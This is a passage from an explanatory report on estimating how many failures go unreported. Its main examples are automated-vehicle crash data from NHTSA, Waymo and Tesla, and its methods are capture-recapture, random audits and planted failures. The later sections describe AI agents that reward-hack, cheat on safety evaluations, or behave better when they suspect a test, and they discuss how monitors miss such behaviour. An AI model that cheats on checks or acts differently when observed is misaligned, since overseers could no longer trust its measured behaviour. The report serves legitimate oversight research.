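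Some companies also reported the wrong type of system, labelling Level 2 driver assistance as an automated driving system or the reverse, which moves a crash from one total to the other. NHTSA has not said how often this happened. Leaving the type blank can remove a crash from both totals. In 2022, NHTSA's chart of Level 2 injuries showed six fatal crashes instead of seven because the field identifying the system was blank in one report. The agency now puts reports with no system type in a third file, so anyone who downloads only the two main files will miss them.

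### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Of the 159 possibly police-reportable crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of those happened with no human driver in the car. Waymo was the only company in the study that published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues compared that rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

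| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

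The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower. The Austin figure is very weak evidence because it depends on two crashes. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure also depends on only two crashes.

The overall result doesn't depend much on the doubtful cases. The researchers counted all of them against Waymo, and they made up 39 of the 64 crashes. Without them, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate. The result also doesn't depend on Waymo having driven mostly in Phoenix. If we weight the human rates by where Waymo drove, the difference is still about 67%.

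A larger concern is that Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. To hide a rate that high, Waymo would have had to leave out 139 crashes of a kind that people often report to the police, or claim 50 million miles after driving only about 16 million. Errors that large seem very unlikely. In San Francisco, however, 14 missing crashes would be enough to raise Waymo's rate to the human rate.

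The data contain no fatal crashes of level 4 vehicles in this period. Teoh and colleagues assumed that none had gone unreported, because a death would have attracted heavy media coverage. That assumption is reasonable for a robotaxi with a company's name on it, though less so if the car contributed to a crash without touching anyone. But the absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in these areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles.

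Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the comparison favours Waymo for a reason unrelated to its driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the possibly reportable crashes, 31 were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which could explain some of the difference in severity. The areas don't match exactly, since the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland, where Waymo was not generally operating. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still crash more often than a careful driver.

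Few researchers will want to repeat this work by hand as fleets grow. An analysis that added the first half of 2025 contained nearly 50% more incidents. The $1,000 damage threshold introduced that June should remove many trivial reports, but it makes later counts hard to compare with earlier ones. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to use standard codes for common types of damage and to adopt the injury scale that police already use. Researchers could then calculate results directly from the downloaded file, as they already can with NHTSA's database of fatal crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

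### What companies redact

Tesla claims confidentiality for all three fields that the order allows companies to withhold, including the narrative. By Electrek's count of NHTSA's data, Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota have redacted almost none. Markey and Blumenthal also describe Tesla as the only company that regularly does this.

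Those figures don't cover robotaxis. In the level 4 reports for 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted part of nearly every narrative and all of a few. Even so, they had to drop only two incidents because the narratives were missing or incomplete.

Tesla argues that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public, according to Electrek. The argument has some force, because competitors could use the reports to follow how each version of Tesla's software performs. Tesla's telemetry also catches more crashes than most rivals' methods, so full publication would expose Tesla to more criticism than a company that collects less. But other large carmakers publish their crash narratives, which suggests that a company can describe a crash without revealing valuable secrets. Tesla might also lose sales if customers learned how its products behave in crashes,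 but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy than losing technology to a competitor.

IIHS wants NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting whole narratives and to give clear guidance on smaller redactions. It sees no reason for companies to redact road names, for example, since other crash databases include them. The request is modest because the order already tells companies to mark the specific words they want withheld. In June 2026 the two senators asked NHTSA why it lets Tesla redact everything.

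Electrek has tried to recover some of the missing information. Tesla's reports still include the city, month, vehicle model, type of road and time of the crash, and often the speed. Electrek converts the time to local time, compares these details with news reports of fatal crashes, and checks that no other crash that month fits. By 15 October 2026 it had matched Tesla's reports to nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. Every news outlet described the car that killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio, as "a sedan". In its report, Tesla identified the car as a Model X and said it had verified that driver assistance was engaged.

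People saw these crashes or their aftermath but could not see whether the software was active. A failure of driver assistance can therefore go unnoticed even when the crash makes the local news. The matches are also a small check on the official data. Electrek had noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from NHTSA's files, and the crash appeared in the next release.

The nine cases do not show that driver assistance caused the deaths. The order's 30-second window means the system may have been off at impact. The driver may also have been at fault or taken ill. In Clute, Texas, a car left the road and ended up in a swimming pool, and police suspected a medical episode. Tesla reported a speed of 104 mph with driver assistance engaged. An unredacted narrative might help explain what happened.

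Redacting the crash narratives may even make Tesla look worse, because members of the public can't tell which crashes to leave out of their own counts. For its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 246 of them (26%), 165 because another vehicle was at fault and 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or Autopilot was not fully engaged.

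### Finding defects and ranking companies

NHTSA can read the full narratives, and it has used them to find defects, which is the order's main purpose. Of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot review, 510 came from reports under the order. NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. In 59 of the 109 that it could time, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled every car equipped with the system.

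A few crash reports can start an investigation. NHTSA began examining how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility after four crash reports, and by March 2026 the investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. The crash-reporting order provides less evidence about faults that rarely cause crashes. NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and four media reports.

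Missing reports can still delay the discovery of a defect. Suppose a fault causes ten reportable crashes and NHTSA needs four reports to notice a pattern. If the maker has a 60% chance of learning of each crash, independently of the others, the chance of at least four reports is about 95%. At 30%, it is about 35%. NHTSA is therefore more likely to find defects in cars that transmit good data, and a lack of reports about cars that don't is poor evidence that they are sound.

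Comparing companies also requires mileage, which NHTSA does not collect under the order. Lambert (2026) counted 236 driver-assistance crashes reported by Tesla for July 2026, four of them fatal, in *Tesla's record month*. That record could reflect more driving or better detection rather than more dangerous systems. Among level 4 companies, Waymo had 488 of the 736 crashes that IIHS analysed, Cruise had 141 and Zoox had 53. Waymo may have had the most crashes only because it drove the most.

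If companies learn of different shares of their crashes, ranking them fairly by crash rate requires an estimate of each company's share as well as accurate mileage. Suppose one maker hears of 80% of its crashes and another hears of 20%, and the first maker's cars crash half as often per mile. The first maker's reported crash rate would still be twice as high as the other's (0.5 × 80/20 = 2).

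## Estimating missing reports from overlapping sources

The expected number of reports is exposure × failure rate × reporting rate, so a report count alone isn't enough to determine how many failures happened. Suppose an operator files 50 reports for a million miles of driving. It may have had 100 failures and reported half of them, or 500 failures and reported a tenth. Collecting more reports of the same kind doesn't help, because exposure and reports determine only the product of the two rates. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and solving it requires outside information about one of the rates.

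Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from the media, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most four incidents a month, while California had up to 22. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it only to 0.20. The mismatch is partly because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of supervised Teslas. Even so, press counts would have been a poor guide to what companies were reporting to the state.

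### Counting with two lists

Capture-recapture uses a second, incomplete list as the outside information. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose a regulator lists 80 incidents, an insurer lists 50, and 20 are on both lists. The regulator therefore knows about 20 of the insurer's 50 incidents, or 40%. If it knows about the same share of all incidents, the total is 80 / 0.4 = 200. In general, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents with *m* in common,

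estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The two lists together contain 80 + 50 − 20 = 110 different incidents, so 90 of the estimated 200 are on neither list. By the same estimate, the regulator's list is 40% complete and the insurer's is 25% complete.

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction fixes both problems:

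estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 81 × 51 / 21 − 1 ≈ 196.

The usual variance formula gives a standard error of about 28, which gives a rough 95% interval from 141 to 250. That interval accounts only for chance, and errors from wrong assumptions in the method can easily be larger.

### What the method assumes

The table changes one thing at a time in the example, where the true total is 200.

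| Assumption | How it might fail | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | The insurer hears of many incidents from the regulator, so the overlap is 30 | 133 |
| Researchers match incidents correctly | They fail to recognise five of the 20 shared incidents | 267 |
| Both lists cover the same closed population | The insurer also lists ten incidents on private land, which the regulator doesn't cover | 240 |
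| Every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list | Severe incidents are more likely to be on both | Too low |

Matching reports is difficult in the US crash data because NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but not the day, and some companies redact the narrative. It would be harder still for software agents, because one list might describe a deleted database and another a day of lost bookings, with nothing to show that they were the same event.

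The last assumption usually causes the most trouble. Suppose 200 crashes consist of 40 severe ones, each with a 90% chance of getting onto either list, and 160 minor ones, with a 20% chance of getting onto list A and a 10% chance for list B. On average, the lists would look like this:

| | Severe | Minor | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| On list B | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| On both | 32.4 | 3.2 | 35.6 |
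| Estimated total | 40 | 160 | 99 |
| True total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The pooled estimate is half the true number of crashes, and only slightly above the 84 on at least one list. Severe crashes make up nearly all of the overlap, so both lists look far more complete than they are.

Estimating the two groups separately recovers the full 200, but only on average. The estimate for minor crashes depends on how many of them appear on both lists, which is about three. By chance, that number could be two, which would give an estimate of 256, or five, which would give 102. Researchers can also separate crashes only by details that the lists record. Whether anybody saw a crash probably affects its chance of getting onto most lists, but few lists record whether anybody did.

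If one of the two lists gives every incident the same chance of being included, unequal chances on the other list don't bias the estimate. A random audit does this by design, so it is a much better second list than another file of complaints.

### What a third list adds

Two lists provide three counts (incidents on the first only, on the second only, and on both). The method uses all three to estimate the total and the completeness of each list, so no count is left to test its assumptions. Three lists provide seven counts, which is enough to test some of those assumptions.

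Suppose 200 incidents happen. The police record 80 of them, the press 50 and insurers 80. Reporters get many of their stories from the police, so those two lists share 30 incidents. Insurers work independently and share 32 with the police and 20 with the press. The three possible pairs then give different answers:

- police and press: 80 × 50 / 30 = 133
- police and insurers: 80 × 80 / 32 = 200
- press and insurers: 50 × 80 / 20 = 200

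The disagreement is a warning that at least one pair is not independent. A fuller model allows for a link between each pair of lists, and estimates the incidents on no list from the seven counts. It multiplies the number on all three lists by the three numbers on exactly one list, then divides by the three numbers on exactly two:

(12 × 30 × 12 × 40) / (18 × 20 × 8) = 60.

The three lists contain 140 different incidents, so the total is 200, which is correct. The model still assumes that the link between police and press is equally strong whether or not an insurer knows about the incident, and there is no way to test that with these three lists.

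Estimates from different pairs of lists can agree and still all be wrong. If we add a third list to the earlier example, with 90% of the severe crashes and 15% of the minor ones, the three pairs of lists give estimates of about 99, 110 and 90. These agree fairly well, but all are about half the true number. The fuller model, which was exactly right about the police and the press, gives about 730 here. A researcher who didn't know the true number would have no good way to choose between 100 and 730.

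The worst problem is that capture-recapture can estimate the failures that every list missed by chance, but not those that had no chance of getting onto any list. Adding more lists does not solve this, and many unwitnessed failures never had a chance of being noticed. Suppose that, besides the 200 incidents above, there were 300 in which an empty car scraped a post, its sensors registered nothing and nobody saw. The counts in the example would not change, so the estimate would still be 200, although the true total would be 500.

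### Where a second list of crashes could come from

The federal crash data used to contain overlapping reports because several companies had to report the same crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that NHTSA's identifiers linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and its contractor Transdev. These reports would have been poorly suited to capture-recapture because the two companies in each pair shared much of their information. If two such companies each reported 150 crashes and 149 matched, the formula would give a total of 151, however many crashes both had missed. NHTSA therefore lost little that could have helped estimate unknown crashes when it ended most duplicate reporting in 2025.

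California's files have the same weakness. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes how operators there may have to report to NHTSA, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and its utilities commission. Comparing the three files can reveal filing errors, where a crash is in one file and wrongly absent from another, but it can't reveal crashes the operator never noticed, because those will be missing from all three.

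Insurance claims are more promising because they start with someone outside the company. But a claim that reaches the operator also counts as notice under the crash-reporting order, so the operator must then report the crash if the order covers it. The resulting overlap between claims and federal reports would make the federal data look more complete than it is. Victims also can't claim against the operator unless they know whom to blame. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car overnight and drives away, the car's owner will probably claim on their own policy, and the insurer will have no record that a robotaxi was involved.

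Even so, an auditor could use insurance claims to check compliance, since any reportable crash that leads to a claim should also have a federal report. So far, researchers have mostly used claims in place of crash reports. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that compared liability claims over 3.8 million driverless Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. The study found that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

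Police files depend less on the operator, but they mostly contain the more serious crashes, which operators are also most likely to know about. The coded fields in the federal data are better than the narratives for matching crashes to police files. In Jang's data, 512 crashes had a police agency named in the coded fields, but at least 237 of the narratives did not mention the police.

Hospital records can reveal injuries that are missing from police records. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes how San Francisco's public health department matched hospital records of severe traffic injuries with police reports. The city's police had no report for 39% of the severely injured vehicle occupants, 33% of the cyclists and 28% of the pedestrians. If the police had reports for 100 severely injured occupants, and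 those were 61% of the total, the total would be about 100 / 0.61, or 164. Some of the missing cases may have had a report from another police force, or one that the researchers failed to match.

No published study appears to have matched individual police, insurance or hospital records to the federal reports to estimate how many automated-vehicle crashes are missing. Electrek came closest when it matched Tesla's reports with news stories, but it was trying to identify particular fatal crashes. Robotaxis would be a good place to start, because police and insurers can identify the owner from the number plate.

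There also appears to be no published capture-recapture study of AI incidents. A rough estimate can be made from the small overlap check by Wang and colleagues, which had 20 incidents from one repository and 16 from another, with six in both. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 50 incidents, with a 95% interval that extends to about 72, compared with the 30 they saw.

That estimate is probably too low even for incidents of this narrow kind, because both repositories rely on the press. The OECD's monitor does too, so adding it as a third list would not help much at present. The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Those would be more useful for estimation, since a regulator inspecting a company's logs can find an incident that no journalist has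 heard of.

### Estimating minor crashes from serious ones

Another method needs only one list. It assumes that the list includes nearly all serious crashes and that the normal ratio of minor to serious crashes is known from another source. If the list has 50 serious crashes and there are normally six minor crashes for each serious one, there should be about 300 minor crashes. If the list has only 90, it is missing about 210, and the reporting rate for minor crashes is about 30%.

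Scanlon and colleagues provide figures to try this on. The table counts passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2022, excluding those on motorways. The count for crashes without injury is the total minus the count for crashes with an injury.

| | United States | Phoenix area | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in crashes with an injury | 2,583,558 | 30,791 | 3,426 |
| Vehicles in crashes without injury | 6,185,393 | 76,376 | 1,623 |
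| Vehicles in crashes with an air bag deployed | 2,070,647 | 32,748 | 1,539 |
| Without injury, per vehicle in an injury crash | 2.39 | 2.48 | 0.47 |
| Without injury, per vehicle in an air-bag crash | 2.99 | 2.33 | 1.05 |

Based on the national ratio of no-injury to injury crashes, San Francisco should have had about 8,200 vehicles in crashes without injury. It recorded 1,623, so about 6,600 are missing. Incomplete police reporting is a likely explanation. The California Highway Patrol, which compiles the state's crash database, acknowledges that some police agencies send it reports of only some of their property-damage crashes, or none. Scanlon and colleagues could not establish whether San Francisco's police are among them.

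But San Francisco is dense and full of pedestrians, so its crashes may really cause injuries more often. Air-bag deployment is another measure of seriousness. If the city matched the national ratio of no-injury crashes to air-bag crashes, it would have had about 4,600 vehicles in crashes without injury, which leaves about 3,000 missing from the reports. Both measures suggest a substantial gap, but using air bags instead of injuries cuts the estimate by more than half. The gap was large enough that Waymo (2025) stopped displaying comparisons with police-reported crashes on its safety website, though it still offers them for download.

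For driverless cars, some common measures of seriousness don't work well:

- **Towing.** Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. The automated car was usually the one that got hit, often while stationary, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor.
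- **Injuries.** An empty car has nobody in it to hurt. Among driverless crashes that met a minimum level of severity, 44% of those with a passenger aboard caused an injury, compared with 14% of those without.

A regulator could still use the method to spot an operator that isn't learning of all its minor crashes. Waymo says that in 41% of the crashes it has reported to NHTSA, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. (The figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.) Suppose another operator with similar cars reports 57 harder crashes and only three below 1 mph. At Waymo's ratio, it should have had about 40 light crashes (57 × 0.41 / 0.59), so about 37 may be missing. Waymo's figure varies from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco, which would put the number missing between 26 and 40. The comparison would also have to use crashes from the same period,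 because of the damage threshold introduced in June 2025.

The mix of crash types can also suggest missing reports. When a driverless car hits a post at night, no other driver can report it, so an operator with poor detection would report suspiciously few single-vehicle crashes. Jang found that the share of driverless crashes involving only one vehicle was 19% to 56% of the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions. But the share was also low among crashes with a deployed air bag or a significant injury, which an operator could hardly overlook, so better driving is a more likely explanation than missing reports.

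### The crashes that human drivers don't report

When driverless cars are compared with human drivers, more crash reports are missing for the humans. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a study for NHTSA, uses police records, insurance data and a telephone survey to estimate that police received no report of more than half of US crashes in 2019. It puts the unreported share at about 60% for crashes with only property damage and 32% for crashes with a non-fatal injury. One reason is that drivers in minor collisions want to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

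Waymo's researchers correct for this by dividing the police-reported number by the share of crashes that reach the police. If 32% are missing, they divide by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. If 60% are missing, the number becomes 2.5 times as large. The correction for minor crashes is therefore very sensitive to the percentage. A second study, which recorded volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors, estimated that 84% of property-damage crashes went unreported, and this multiplies the number by 6.25. Scanlon and colleagues tried both percentages for property damage:

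| US human drivers, 2022 | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|
| Police-reported, no correction | 4.10 |
| All crashes, if 60% of property-damage crashes are missing | 8.94 |
| All crashes, if 84% of property-damage crashes are missing | 19.8 |

The choice of human crash rate can reverse a comparison. Kusano and colleagues studied 1.76 million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco. Waymo's rate for crashes with any damage was 57% above the human rate based on police reports and corrected with the 60% figure, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. It was 70% below the human rate from a study of ride-hailing cars fitted with sensors in the same city. The sensor study's rate is probably too high for this comparison, since it seems to include events such as hitting a kerb without damage. The corrected police rate may be too low, because California's database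 omits some property-damage crashes that drivers did report. Given such a wide range, Kusano and colleagues were right to conclude that the comparison for minor crashes was inconclusive.

The correction matters much less for injury crashes. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, its injury crash rate was 85% below the human rate with the correction and 78% below without it. Only three Waymo crashes over those miles involved an injury, so chance affected the comparison more than the correction did.

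Teoh and colleagues call this approach reasonable but point out that it assumes the crashes people don't report to the police resemble the minor ones that operators report. The telephone survey asked people about crashes with any damage, so nobody knows how minor a crash they remembered or thought worth mentioning. The researchers at Waymo concede this, and add that some of the underlying data are more than a decade old and that a national percentage may not fit a particular city. Hospital records from San Francisco support that last concern. The police there had no report for 39% of severely injured occupants, while Blincoe and colleagues put the national figure at 6% for serious injuries and 27% for moderate ones, although the definitions differ.

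The correction also has no confidence interval, because it combines several sources. Waymo gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Using the second figure would mean multiplying reported crashes by 3.3 instead of 2.5.

Leaving out the correction can be a worse mistake. Cummings (2024) compared all the crashes Waymo reported under the federal order with police-reported crashes nationwide, and concluded that Waymo's cars crashed about four times as often as human drivers. Kusano and colleagues rightly object that only the Waymo count included minor crashes.

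Scanlon and colleagues found a separate error in five earlier studies, which compared the number of an operator's cars that crashed with the number of human crashes instead of the number of vehicles in those crashes. The 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the human rate is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Only the vehicle rate is comparable with a fleet's rate, because an operator counts each of its cars that crashes and doesn't count the other car's miles.

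By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, enough to make chance a minor concern. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the 32% correction, the human rate is about 2.56, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. Waymo's rate is also 82% lower for air-bag crashes and 95% lower for crashes with a serious injury or a death, using uncorrected human rates for both.

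These comparisons correct for missing reports only in the human data, if at all, and assume that Waymo reports all of its own injury crashes. Waymo's true injury rate would match the uncorrected human rate only if Waymo reported just 26% of its injury crashes (0.67 / 2.56), which is very unlikely. For crashes that only dent a bumper, whether Waymo looks better or worse than a human driver depends entirely on which human figure is used.

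## Estimating missing reports from audits and planted failures

Capture-recapture cannot count failures that had no chance of appearing on any list. An operator that keeps logs can avoid much of this problem by drawing a random sample of runs and examining each one. A failure that nobody noticed is then as likely to enter the sample as one that was reported in the news. Outsiders can't do this because they have no full list of runs, though a regulator could if it had the power to demand the logs.

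### Random audits

Suppose an agent completes 1,000,000 runs in a year. An auditor reads 3,000 of them, picked at random, and finds six failures. That is a rate of 0.2%, so there were probably about 2,000 failures that year. With a count this small, chance could easily have produced three or ten instead. The 95% interval for a count of six runs from 2.2 to 13.1, which corresponds to roughly 730 to 4,350 failures in the million runs.

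If the operator reported 40 failures that year, its reporting rate was about 2% (40 / 2,000). Across the interval, the rate ranges from 0.9% to 5.5%, so even this small audit shows that the operator reported very few of its failures. But the audit and the reports have to use the same definition of failure. If only two of the six failures met the reporting rule, there were about 670 reportable failures and the reporting rate was 6%.

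The precision depends mainly on how many failures the auditor finds. The table assumes that the failure rate is the same throughout and that each run takes ten minutes to read.

| Runs read | Failures found | Estimated total | 95% interval | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 240 to 7,200 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 730 to 4,350 | 500 hours |
| 12,000 | 24 | 2,000 | 1,280 to 2,980 | 2,000 hours |
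| 50,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,630 to 2,430 | 8,333 hours |

If an auditor reads 3,000 runs chosen at random from a million and finds no failures, that result is still compatible with up to about 1,000 failures in the million. If a share *p* of runs fail, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure is about 3/*n*. To lower the limit to about 100 failures in the million, the auditor would have to read 30,000 runs and find no failures.

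The sample also has to come from a complete list of runs. If the list consists of saved logs, it omits any run that crashed before saving one. The auditor can check the list against a count from another source, such as the model provider's bill.

### Reading more of the risky runs

An auditor can learn more from 3,000 runs by reading a larger share of the ones that are likely to contain failures. Suppose 50,000 of the million runs involved deleting data or spending money, and the other 950,000 did neither. The auditor reads 1,000 of the risky runs and finds 30 failures, then reads 2,000 of the ordinary runs and finds one. Each risky run in the sample represents 50 runs, and each ordinary one represents 475, so the estimated total is

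30 × 50 + 1 × 475 = 1,975.

Without the weights, the estimate would be 31 failures in 3,000 runs, or about 10,300 in the million, which is too high by a factor of five.

At these failure rates, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 6,500 runs. However, it depends heavily on the single failure found among the ordinary runs. If the auditor had found none there, the estimate would have been 1,500, and if they had found two, 2,450. Skipping the ordinary runs would still be a mistake, because any failures of a kind nobody had thought of as risky would be among them.

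Auditors can also use a monitor's flags to decide which runs to sample more heavily. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating on programming tasks spreads between AI agents. An automatic detector flagged suspected cheats, and language models that did not know the experimental condition then checked every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. In an audit with this design, each cheat found in the 10% sample would count as ten in the estimated total. The flagged submissions needed checking too, since only 78% of the flags were correct in the first experiment. After Vaid revised the detector, at least 99% were correct in the next six. These percentages depend on the accuracy of the language models that did the checking.

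### Correcting for an imperfect monitor

Reading 3,000 runs takes about 500 hours, so an operator may prefer to run a monitor on all million and work from its flags. But the share of runs that the monitor flags is not the share that failed, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the failures that the monitor missed. If *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

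flag rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Solving this for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. They usually write it in terms of *sensitivity*, which is the detection rate, and *specificity*, which is one minus the false alarm rate:

estimated failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, and it flags 1.2% of runs. The estimated failure rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.69, or about 0.29%, which would be about 2,900 failures in the million runs.

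When failures are this rare, a tiny error in the specificity ruins the estimate. If the specificity is 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimated failure rate halves to about 0.15%. At 98.8% it is zero, and below that it is negative. This happens because roughly 10,000 of the monitor's 12,000 flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two large numbers. To measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the operator would need to test the monitor on about 150,000 runs already known to be faultless. If 20% of runs failed, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity would move the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

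For rare failures, it is better to read a random sample of the flagged runs. Suppose the operator reads 600 of the 12,000 and confirms 101 failures. That implies about 2,020 real failures among all the flagged runs, and dividing by the 70% detection rate gives a total of about 2,900. Allowing for sampling error in the 600 runs, the range is 2,400 to 3,400. The reading takes about 100 hours. This method doesn't require the false alarm rate, but it does require the detection rate, which the operator has to measure in some other way.

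### Planted failures

An operator can measure its monitoring's detection rate by planting failures in the records and counting how many the monitoring finds. Suppose it plants 200 failures and the monitoring finds 140, or 70%. In the same period, the monitoring also finds 35 real failures, which reviewers confirm. If it finds real failures at the same rate, there were 35 / 0.7 = 50 of them, and it missed about 15. Allowing for chance in both numbers gives a range of roughly 40 to 60 for the total number of real failures. The method is similar to capture-recapture, with planted failures in place of marked fish.

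The estimate of real failures is too low if planted failures are easier to spot than real ones, which they often will be. People tend to invent obvious failures, such as a deleted table or a payment to the wrong account. If there were 100 real failures and monitoring found 35% of them but 70% of the planted ones, the operator would divide the 35 detected failures by 0.7 and estimate a total of 50.

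Planting failures of varying difficulty reduces this error. Suppose half of the 200 were blatant, of which monitoring found 95, and half were subtle, of which it found 45. The overall detection rate is still 70%. If eight of the 35 real failures were blatant and 27 were subtle, the estimate becomes

8 / 0.95 + 27 / 0.45 ≈ 68.

That is 18 more than the simple calculation gave. It still misses any kind of failure that nobody thought to plant.

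Real past failures are more realistic tests of a monitor than invented ones. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a monitor that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built to find models cheating on its cybersecurity tests. AISI estimated the monitor's miss rate using cheats that its staff had identified by hand. That set omits any cheats the staff overlooked, and the monitor may well overlook the same ones. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

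Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts was an accidental small test of this kind, because the company already knew about four incidents. The search found all four, which is reassuring, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

An operator also needs to measure its detection rate again when the agent changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A detection rate measured on one model could therefore be too high for its successor, and an operator that relied on it would underestimate how many failures it missed.

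### Agents that suspect a test

Planting failures in finished logs tests the monitor. An operator may also want to test the agent by giving it tasks designed to elicit failures and counting how often it fails. That count is a poor estimate of the failure rate in real use if the agent behaves differently on tasks that look like tests.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's latest results, published in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Suspicion also seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, describes research on models' internal states that found unspoken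 signs of suspecting a test in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, compared with less than 1% of normal use.

Suppose an agent fails in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the operator will measure a failure rate of about 2.1% (0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 5%). In real use, where the agent almost never suspects a test, the rate will be close to 5%.

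Nobody has published the size of this gap for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the model, its internal states linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An operator can measure the gap for its own agent by comparing the failure rate in tests with the rate in a random audit of real runs. If the two rates differ, the audit is the better guide to real use.

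An AI monitor might also recognise a planted transcript as artificial and look at it more carefully than usual. The best defence is probably to change a single step in a real transcript, so that almost everything the monitor reads is genuine.

### Failures that come in groups

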